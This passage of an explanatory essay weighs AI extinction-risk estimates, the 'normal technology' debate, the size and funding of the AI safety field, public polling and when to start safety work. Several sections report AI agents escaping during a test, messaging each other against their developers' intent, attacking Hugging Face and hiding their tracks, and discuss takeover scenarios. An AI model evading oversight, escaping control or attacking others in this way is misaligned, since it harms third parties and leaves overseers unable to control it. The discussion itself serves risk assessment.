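| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | above 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takes over, if people build it as fast as they can | about 50% |

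Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because they are estimates of different things. Christiano's coin flip applies to a world in which people take no extra care. He hopes people will do better, though he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. An AI takeover would also not necessarily kill everyone.

The tournament figures are old as well. Qureshi expects both groups would now predict powerful AI much sooner and would probably raise their estimates of the risk. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to trust the low figure less, though forecasters who are wrong about how fast AI improves could still be right that it won't kill everyone.

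All of these numbers are weak evidence, mainly because nobody can check them. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, we can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. Human extinction can happen only once, so forecasts of it can't be checked this way. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be scored fairly soon, and that skill may not carry over to a question about 2100. AI researchers know how to build the systems, but the risk also depends on how governments, armies and markets respond, and most of them have no special knowledge of that. It also isn't surprising that safety researchers give high numbers, since people who think AI may kill everyone have more reason to join the field.

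Another problem is that "5%" can mean different things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of an asteroid called YR4. In early 2025 astronomers thought it had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already fixed, and more measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on decisions people haven't made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of an AI system turning catastrophically against its makers is like the asteroid risk, in that the true risk may be zero and research could show that it is.

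They call such a risk "speculative", but the example also supports taking it seriously for a while. When astronomers found a 2% chance of an impact, they kept measuring until they knew the answer. Estimates of AI risk are too poor to distinguish 1% from 5%, but they are good enough to make "practically zero" hard to defend with confidence. Even a 0.38% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths.

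### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor have made the most developed case against alarm. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and expect it to change the world a great deal over several decades.

Their main reason is that after a method is invented, companies still have to turn it into products, and then people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

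Safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI. Epic, a medical software company, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does little to help find patients whose doctors haven't noticed the infection. A nurse who has worked with a tool like this may doubt that AI will be running hospitals in three years. If AI spreads slowly everywhere, the third step of Qureshi's argument fails, and people have time to find and fix the problems.

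Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the danger comes less from intelligence than from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors, but their tools and knowledge let them alter the climate. On this view, a very capable AI system is dangerous only if it gains power, and people can limit how much it gets. They can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it only the access it needs, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them as quickly as possible, the owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

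This argument depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people with AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Christiano disagrees and counts persuasion among the advantages AI would have in a takeover.

On policy, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop the fraud. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training do more. They also oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that concentrates power and may leave defenders without the tools they need.

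The events of 2026 weakened part of this case. The essay treats deployment as the main source of risk, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. Slow adoption gives no protection against a system that causes harm before anyone has adopted it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

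Kapoor and Narayanan had already conceded something similar about misuse in May 2026, when they pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepted their account of jobs, since unemployment was below 5% and employment was rising even in some occupations that had seemed vulnerable, but he was much more pessimistic about cyberattacks and biological weapons. His combination of views fits the evidence well, because slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will soon replace most workers but offers little protection against hackers.

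Another part of their case has held up better. They expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, in forms people could notice and respond to. The agents in July were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reaction was fierce. But there may be other incidents that nobody has found. According to enikos.gr, a different set of OpenAI's agents had got on to an abandoned German programming wiki as early as May, and outside researchers revealed this only after the July attack. Cotra worries that future swarms will cover their tracks better.

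Some critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the view itself seems to imply that a few decades of progress will lead to something very much like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do. Much of that change could happen during the nurse's career. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can keep improving until it covers the full range of human abilities. This is too simple, because AI could match people at everything and still take decades to spread, or fall well short of them and still help someone shut down a power grid.

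New models don't settle the argument as easily as people on either side hope. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) thought it strange that people adopted their view after GPT-5's disappointing release, because their thesis had never depended on a single model. By the same reasoning, a very good model in 2026 doesn't refute the thesis.

### The limits of current methods

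Other sceptics think powerful AI is a long way off. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that developing superintelligent AI would be extremely risky unless people first made progress on getting it to pursue the right goals. But it argues that such AI is remote, so policymakers and researchers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

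Its evidence is that the usual approach of adding data and computing power had begun to bring diminishing returns. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, was only a modest improvement and made up answers about 37% of the time. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks AI will also need symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules. LeCun and the computer scientist Jacob Browning wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone learns about words rather than the world, and so would never approximate human intelligence.

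LeCun's more specific predictions have done badly. In 2022 he claimed that models like ChatGPT would never be able to say what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table, because no text describes anything so basic. Qureshi notes that models now explain this easily. LeCun's broader claim about language could still be true, but it matters less now because companies have added other kinds of training, such as rewarding a model for correctly solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

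Brookings observed that the gains from newer methods were smaller than earlier ones and mostly in science, mathematics, logic and coding. This may be a good reason to doubt that AI will soon manage a hospital ward. But hacking and AI research depend heavily on coding, so the finding is much less reassuring there, and a system could break into Hugging Face without being able to do any of a nurse's work.

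Brookings also wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities, and OpenAI made the measurements itself, so outsiders should treat the claim with caution. It is still some evidence, which weakens Brookings' conclusion that there was "plenty of time" because that conclusion depended on there being none.

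The long record of failed predictions is a better argument against alarm. The organisers of a 1956 conference at Dartmouth hoped that ten people could make significant progress towards thinking machines in two months. In 1993 Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and anyone who had planned their life around that date would have planned badly. Sceptics have also been wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s the physicists Millikan, Rutherford and Einstein all predicted that people would never be able to use nuclear power. The record is a strong reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence about how dangerous the technology will be when it does arrive.

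### Who is raising the alarm

Another complaint is that the public hears about AI mainly from people who build it. The latest round of worry began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect criticized reporters for rarely asking where such claims came from. It argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are brilliant.

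The companies also have money at stake. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* (2026) points out that a controlled slowdown would help preserve the leading companies' advantage. At the time, the top two in America were preparing to go public. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it makes software sound like a person who has turned bad and obscures other important issues.

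These are good reasons to discount a number like Hubinger's, but they apply less to reports of the July attack, because much of the detail came from outside researchers, although OpenAI had invited them. OpenAI's response to the RubyGems attack doesn't fit the theory well either, because a company that wanted its product to sound terrifying would have little reason to call the agents' actions benign.

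Sceptics have motives too. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its author admits to the same wish. More usefully, the writer at Talking Points Memo suggests ignoring what a program supposedly wanted and asking what it did. In July, more than a thousand programs exchanged messages that their developers had meant to prevent, and hundreds of them attacked another company. The writer distrusts much of the AI world but still doesn't think people should dismiss the danger.

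### What each view implies for a person's hours

If the nurse agrees with Christiano, her ten free hours a week matter a great deal, and soon. He thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as next year, and might succeed. On that view, she should look for useful work she can do now, and would need a good reason to spend the time on anything that takes five years to produce results.

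If she agrees with the superforecasters, she has less reason to worry about her own future, but she can't dismiss work on AI risk. In the worked example, even with a 0.38% risk, a full-time AI worker came out ahead of the malaria donor by a factor of 160, provided that extra people could reduce the risk reasonably well. Before giving up her evenings, she should find out whether anyone has a plan that her help would advance.

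Brookings would have her leave extinction risk to researchers and give most of her attention to harms AI is already causing. This could be a sensible use of her time, but only if powerful AI is still far off. She would have to recheck that, which might take a few evenings a year.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves a sceptic with more to do than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about surveillance, inequality and job losses, and want society to prepare for attacks on computer systems and for biological weapons. Much of that preparation happens in places like hospitals. The nurse could ask how her hospital tests an AI tool before relying on it, or help plan how her ward would keep giving patients the right drugs if an attack took its computers down for a week.

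## Whether AI risk is still neglected

The value of an extra worker on AI risk depends partly on how many people already work on the dangers full time and how much money pays for their work. The nurse can't tell either from how often she now hears about AI at work, on the radio and from her children, so all that talk doesn't show that her ten hours aren't needed. Public attention matters in a different way, because it affects what governments and companies do.

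### How many people work on it

In December 2022, 80,000 Hours raised its estimate of the field's size from 300 people to 400. Hilton (2023) explained in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* that the number is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each give half their working week count as one. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

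Hilton left out people still training for such work, and engineers who built general AI systems that safety researchers might also use. He also left out work that might reduce the risk indirectly, such as much of AI ethics and efforts to prevent war between great powers. He thought there might be another 800 people in complementary roles such as support staff, but was very unsure of that number.

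Hilton made three estimates of the number of people in the field, using different lists of organisations and researchers. Two came to about 350 and the other to 680, and he combined them into one figure with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. The work took about two days. He doubted that more work would change anyone's decision, since the field was tiny whether it had 300 people or 400.

A 2025 analysis that Qureshi cites counted 1,100 people working on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same analyst had counted 400 in 2022, so the field seems to have nearly tripled in three years. The analysis covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and its figures for each one are rough. It lists 10 people at one research centre, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It lists 25 at another institute, but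 an employee there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them dealt with relevant questions.

A lot of safety research also happens outside these organisations. By one automated count, safety papers made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the first two of those conferences in 2026. Most of the 2026 safety papers had no visible connection to an AI safety organisation or funder. Some of this research may have little to do with catastrophe, but it is a good reason to think 1,100 is too low. Qureshi agrees, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control alone, and that tens of people work on each of many other risks.

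On a like-for-like basis, the field's growth since 2022 is closer to threefold than tenfold. The estimates rise about tenfold, from 400 to 1,100 to "a few thousand", but much of the last increase comes from including more kinds of people.

80,000 Hours also estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. These are mainly people building AI, not people making it safe. The estimate suggests that up to ten researchers are advancing AI for each of the 1,000 working on alignment and control. The two groups overlap, because some safety researchers work at the companies that build the systems.

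Qureshi compares the AI risk field with The Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has over 8,000. The comparison is a little unfair because those totals include accountants and fundraisers. Hilton's total would have tripled if he had included his 800 people in complementary roles. Even so, The Nature Conservancy alone has about as many staff as Qureshi thinks the whole AI risk field has, and many other organisations work on the environment.

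### What growth does to the value of one more person

With logarithmic returns, if the field grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the next person to join contributes a tenth as much. The table applies the earlier example, in which doubling the field removes a tenth of the risk, to fields of different sizes.

| People in the field | Share of the risk one more person removes | Expected lives saved if the risk is 5% | Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.38% |
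|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.036% | 144,000 | 11,000 |
| 1,100 | 0.013% | 52,000 | 4,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.0029% | 11,500 | 880 |
| 50,000 | 0.00029% | 1,150 | 88 |

The malaria donor in that example saved 5.5 lives. In a field of 50,000, the AI worker would still save 16 times as many at the lower risk, but 80,000 Hours would call a gap of that size close to a toss-up. If the risk were also a hundred times harder to reduce, the worker would save less than one life, far fewer than the donor. A much larger field would therefore greatly weaken the case for joining it, but wouldn't defeat the case unless another estimate also turned out to be much worse.

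The logarithmic formula may exaggerate how quickly an extra person's contribution shrinks as the field grows. If AI risk research is still young enough to follow Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern, an extra person in a field ten times larger contributes about a third as much, rather than the tenth the formula implies.

Developers keep making AI systems more capable, so a larger safety field may be no closer to solving the problem. This is a good reason to think that the danger remains, but an extra person still adds less than when the field was smaller. Suppose that what matters is the ratio of safety researchers to developers, and that there are 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 developers. One more safety researcher raises the ratio by 0.1%. If both groups double, the ratio stays the same, but one more safety researcher then raises it by only 0.05%.

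But other things haven't stayed equal since 2022. In the earlier example, a person who thought catastrophe was 5% likely before the July attack should have raised that estimate to about 14% afterward. The new estimate is 2.7 times as high, which almost exactly offsets the near-tripling of the field. Someone who learned nothing from the attack should think the case for joining is a little over a third as strong as it was in 2022, unless something else has changed their mind about the risk or about how much people can do to reduce it.

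None of these counts shows how many people would be enough. A reader asked Hilton whether 80,000 Hours wanted the 400 to become 500 or 500,000, since the answer would show how understaffed the field was. A reply in 2025 suggested that a few thousand might be the minimum, based on what similar problems had needed. If that and Qureshi's estimate are both right, the field has only just reached the minimum. This is a weak argument for staying away, because nobody knows whether AI risk is like those problems, and a field with just enough people has no margin for error in its plans.

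### How much money goes to it

80,000 Hours gives spending figures for several other causes. Donors spend about $6–10 billion a year on climate change, and all climate finance, public and private, comes to about $1.6 trillion. Philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on pandemic prevention, and total spending on preventing the very worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. The campaign to end factory farming gets about $400 million.

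Multiplying the headcounts by a cost per person gives a rough estimate of annual spending on AI risk. At $200,000 a year per person, including salary, computing and office space, 1,100 people cost $220 million and 5,000 cost $1 billion. The $200,000 is a guess, and large experiments on AI systems could cost much more. But even $5 billion, five times the higher estimate, would be less than climate philanthropy alone.

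The $1.6 trillion is a poor comparison because it includes solar farms and other investments that people make for profit. AI companies also spend money making their products more reliable, and some of that spending reduces the risk of catastrophe but isn't included in any count of safety staff. The philanthropic figures are a closer comparison. Going by those figures, donors give between 6 and 45 times as much to climate change as is spent on reducing AI risk, on these assumptions.

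AI risk is less neglected than factory farming. An AI risk field with 5,000 people would cost more than twice what donors give to end factory farming, which affects around a trillion animals a year. A donor who gave moral weight to animals and chose causes only by neglectedness would have good reason to choose farmed animals, so the case for AI risk also has to rest on its scale.

All of these sums are small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that, according to 80,000 Hours, AI companies have gathered to build AI that outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. If AI risk work costs $1 billion a year, a company could outspend everyone else in the field by moving a small share of its budget to safety. This may be the best argument for trying to influence the companies instead of adding one more researcher outside them, though a company's management can cut its safety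 budget when a competitor gets ahead.

### Worry and salience

Polls that ask directly about AI find plenty of worry. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post found that 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%). While 57% thought AI was bad for society, half thought it was good for them personally.

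AI does far worse on salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things people name or act on. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. The closest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology". In September 2026, the latest month in its table, 1% of people gave an answer in that category, compared with 30% who named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. The share for computers and technology hadn't been higher in any month since January.

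Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone for its July poll, and 1% of that sample is about a dozen people. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so the dozen may include people worried about social media or phones. Others who fear that AI will take their job may be counted under unemployment, which was also at 1% in September.

Many more people choose AI when pollsters offer it as an option. In an October AP-NORC poll, about four in ten registered voters wanted new laws regulating AI to be a high priority for the next Congress (National Herald, *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*). About as many wanted Congress to investigate the Trump administration, and twice as many wanted it to lower living costs. The poll sampled 1,119 adults and had a margin of error of 3.9 points (Fakti.bg, *Americans want Congress to cut spending and end war*). Later that month,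 Gallup reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

The gap between four in ten in the AP-NORC poll and one in a hundred in Gallup's comes partly from the questions. Voters could give several issues high priority in the AP-NORC poll, while most people give Gallup only one or two answers. Gallup also asks about the country's problems today, so a person who thinks AI may kill everyone in fifteen years could still answer "inflation". But the gap suggests that most people who worry about AI when a pollster raises it are usually thinking about other things.

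An issue near the bottom of Gallup's table may not be neglected. In September, the environment, including climate change, also got 1%, even though climate change has an enormous workforce across large charities, government departments and industries.

Much of the worry about AI also has nothing to do with catastrophe. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) found that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre near them, including 48% who were strongly opposed. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reports growing concern about AI's effects on the environment. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Protesting against a data centre's water use may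 slow AI down a little, but it won't help anyone find out whether a model is trying to escape its sandbox.

Democrats and Republicans also differ in how much they worry. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats thought the risks of AI were very serious, against 29% of Republicans. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, but so did 24% of Republicans, so the worry isn't confined to one party.

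### An essay with millions of views

In February 2026 an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, reportedly drew more than 70 million views. Because a view can be just a glance, far fewer people will have read it to the end. Fortune published a shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). In it Shumer compares the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. He thinks AI will turn out to be much bigger than Covid.

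His evidence comes mostly from his own job. He tells the AI in plain English what app he wants, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to find that it has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it and fixed what didn't work. He expects people in law, finance, medicine, accounting and customer service to have the same experience within one to five years, perhaps less. He cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

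Shumer tells readers to pay $20 a month for the best AI tools and spend an hour a day trying to get them to do something new. He also recommends building savings, being careful about new debt, and moving towards work that is hard to replace, such as jobs that require someone to be there in person or a licensed person to take responsibility. The nurse's job has both features.

An hour a day for six months is about 180 hours, or roughly 70% of the nurse's free time. She might enjoy it, and learning what AI can do would help her judge claims about it. But the version in Fortune doesn't discuss extinction, biological weapons or loss of control, and nothing it recommends would make a catastrophe less likely. Shumer admits that he has almost no influence over what is about to happen. He thinks a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are deciding it.

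Part of his advice also works only if most people ignore it. He says the advantage of being early disappears once everyone has caught on. The nurse may well gain from learning to use AI before her colleagues, but if they all learn at the same time, none of them gets ahead. Work that lowers the chance of a catastrophe, by contrast, protects all of them, including those who have never heard of it.

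The essay had no visible effect on answers to Gallup's question. The share of Americans who named technology was below 1% in February, March and May, and 1% in April. The poll excludes readers outside the United States, and American readers may have become more worried without ranking AI above the cost of living. The news about the attack on Hugging Face had little more effect. The share was below 1% in July, and 1% in August and September.

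An essay can still matter if it influences only a few readers. If one view in 100,000 led someone to take up full-time work on AI risk, 70 million views would bring in 700 people, more than half as many as the 2025 analysis counted. Nobody has measured how many people did this. But Shumer's piece lists ways for readers to protect their own careers and doesn't suggest where those who want to help could go.

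### Whether all the talk has ended the neglect

80,000 Hours argues that few people work on the specific dangers of AI, even if it can feel as if people talk about nothing but AI. This is a good answer to someone considering a full-time job in the field, because widespread discussion of AI doesn't get models tested. People may also be less preoccupied with AI than it seems. When Gallup asks Americans what is wrong with the country, they name at least a dozen other subjects more often.

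But attention and work are less separate than the reply implies. When the public and politicians worry about something, governments hire people to deal with it. About 135 of the 1,100 people counted in the 2025 analysis worked at government bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union that opened in 2023 or 2024, soon after extinction from AI became front-page news. If the events of 2026 have a similar effect, the field could be much larger in a few years. Someone who needs three years to retrain should consider how large the field will be when she enters it. If it grew at the same rate as between 2022 and 2025, it would have nearly tripled again by then.

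Public pressure can also reduce the danger without adding any full-time workers. A law that forced companies to monitor their agents properly might do more than several hundred extra researchers. In that case, a count of full-time workers understates how much society is doing about AI risk, and AI risk is less neglected than 80,000 Hours suggests. How much less depends on whether people who want such laws press for them. With 1% naming technology as the country's main problem, a politician could ignore the subject without losing many votes.

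How much the nurse can add therefore depends on what she has to offer. Most of her colleagues probably already agree that AI is worrying, so trying to persuade them of that will change little. If she can get them to ask for something specific, she is doing something much rarer. If she has a skill that safety researchers lack, her full-time work would probably contribute less now than in 2022, assuming the same level of danger, but the field is still small enough for one person to make a noticeable difference to a team.

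The shortage is also very uneven. If returns are logarithmic and two problems are equally large and tractable, joining a group of 30 people working on one is worth about 33 times as much as joining a group of 1,000 working on the other. But the problems may not be equal. Some groups are small because few people have noticed the problem, and others because nobody can think of anything useful to do about it. Before joining a small group, the nurse should ask its members what they would do with another person. The small headcount is a good sign if they have projects waiting for someone with hospital experience, but if they can't name any, she would do better to look elsewhere.

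## Whether effort now is worth more than effort later

Suppose the nurse finds a small group with a project that needs someone like her. She could join this year, or spend a few years getting better at the work first. If she waits, she will be too late if the most dangerous time comes in 2028. But if it comes in 2045, the work she does this year may concern AI systems that nobody uses any more.

### How timing changes the value of work

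In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives one main reason to wait and several to start early. He calls the reason to wait nearsightedness, because people see a distant problem less clearly than a near one. Someone who spends ten years trying to make AI safer may learn that she studied the wrong part of AI safety, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

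But some work is worth more the earlier it happens. If a movement is training the wrong kind of specialist, it wastes less effort if it finds out in its first year than in its tenth. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Recruiting can multiply effort, and Ord guessed that an hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in stages, so people can't leave it all until the last year. Ord was least certain of this reason.

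Ord concluded that people should mostly start by setting a direction, training and recruiting, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He also favoured building money and political influence early, since people can use them against whichever danger turns out to matter.

That advice assumed there was plenty of time. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. The expected date has barely moved, so the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. By Ord's 2014 reasoning, specific research should now be worth considerably more than it was then.

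### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, took the argument for waiting much further. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was probably the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later and, if they saved their money, would have more to spend on it. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it would have been crazy for them to found a field to study either, because a field is only worth building shortly before people need it.

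Hanson allowed for one exception. If one AI system might suddenly leap far ahead of all the others, people could influence it only before the leap, and they would have to start at once because nobody would know when it was coming. He thought such a leap unlikely because most innovation consists of many small improvements. The speed of the best locomotive, for example, rose fairly smoothly. He repeated the point in his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, asking why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if progress wasn't unusually "lumpy".

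Hanson has been right so far that AI progress would not come in sudden jumps that put one system far ahead of the others. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes an index that combines AI's scores on 40 benchmarks. The rate of progress was roughly constant from 2022 to 2024 and has been two to three times faster since, but no system has left the others far behind. Steady progress can still be very fast, though. The length of software task that AI can complete half the time has been doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Hanson expected people to deal with problems as they appeared, but at that speed they may not have time.

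Hanson's advice also depended on human-level AI being at least a century away. Bergal (2019), one of his interviewers, wrote in *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* that this assumption explained much of his disagreement with people who worried about AI risk. Few forecasters now give a median estimate anywhere near that far off.

The July attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for waiting even if AGI is distant. Hanson wanted people to wait until a technology existed in a substantial form, and AI agents now do. Researchers can read what the agents wrote to each other and test ways of stopping them, which is the kind of concrete work he thought useful. He had also argued that one firm losing control of its AI would pose little threat to others, and that liability insurance could cover harm to bystanders. Insurance might compensate Hugging Face, but it couldn't compensate anyone after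 a catastrophe with no survivors.

Hanson's argument still applies to dangers that depend on machines nobody has designed. He also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs as a sign of AI progress. His argument has held up fairly well by that measure, since unemployment was below 5% in 2026.

It is harder to say whether the people who ignored him were right to start when they did. Todd told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that many of those who followed its 2016 advice to work on AI now hold senior positions in research teams, charities and governments. This fits Ord's view that skills and influence keep their value when specific research doesn't. But Todd helped give the advice, and he didn't say how many people followed it and achieved little.

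### When forecasters expect powerful AI

The earliest of the well-known forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In July 2026, the list of AGI questions on the prediction site Metaculus gave October 2032 for the "first general AI system", a single system that can pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050 for AGI in a survey that ended in May. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five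 times the cost, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest, because a company could replace its AI researchers with AI years before AI could do nearly all other office work at a reasonable price. Wiblin points out that replacing them might only double the pace of research if a shortage of computing power held up experiments. But if replacing them started an intelligence explosion, as the AI Futures Project expects, 2050 would be much too late.

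The 2027 forecast is new and rests on a rough measurement. METR, a research group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusion. Their co-author Daniel Kokotajlo has changed his forecasts more than once, and someone who changed career plans each time would have got very little done. A few years ago his median for AI that could do almost all remote jobs was 2027, and he later moved it back. Then in April he brought forward his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

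There are also reasons to think the 2050 estimate is too late. The panel answered before the events of the summer. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders only slightly faster. In December 2025, one of those leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expected AGI in five to ten years, and by October 2026 he expected it in two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has admitted that he uses urgent language partly to get governments' attention.

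Todd's review is good evidence about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show how much further AI has to go. Wiblin describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager ordered 120 eggs with no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. If AI has to handle work that messy before it can replace a research team, the forecasts for 2027 are probably wrong.

Ord thinks that when well-informed people disagree this much about when transformative AI will arrive, everyone else should treat a wide range of dates as plausible. He estimates about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, and his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

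### Why Todd thinks the next five years matter most

80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* calls the next five years "especially critical". In it, Todd argues that the chance of building powerful AI is unusually high until around 2030 and lower afterwards. Companies have improved AI largely by using more computer chips, and Wiblin expects them to be buying a huge fraction of the world's supply by 2030. After that they could no longer expand by taking chips that would have gone into phones and games consoles, so progress would probably slow.

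This argument makes each of the next five years more important than a later year, but it doesn't make AGI likely within five years. If the chance of AGI is 8% a year for five years and 3% a year after that, the chance that it comes in the first five years is about 34%, so it is about twice as likely to come later or not at all.

Todd plans around three scenarios. In the short one, the leading companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in 2030 or even 2028. In the medium one, shortages delay this automation until the early 2030s. In the slow one, current methods stop working or more computing becomes too expensive, and progress plateaus, possibly for several decades.

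The world has the least time to prepare in the short scenario, so there is a case for acting as if it were true. But someone just starting their career can do very little in that scenario, and might still be a student when AGI arrives. Todd thinks that someone who has spent ten years rising through government could be 10 or 100 times more able to help. He therefore suggests that younger people should usually plan for a slower scenario, while people already in senior posts, who have less to gain from more preparation, can concentrate on the next few years.

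In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he also says that people ask about the wrong date and should plan for the years when their own work would matter most. These are probably the years just before and after AGI, but if the change is gradual, there could still be important work 10 or 15 years later. He suggests that most people plan over at least five to ten years.

### Acting now or training first

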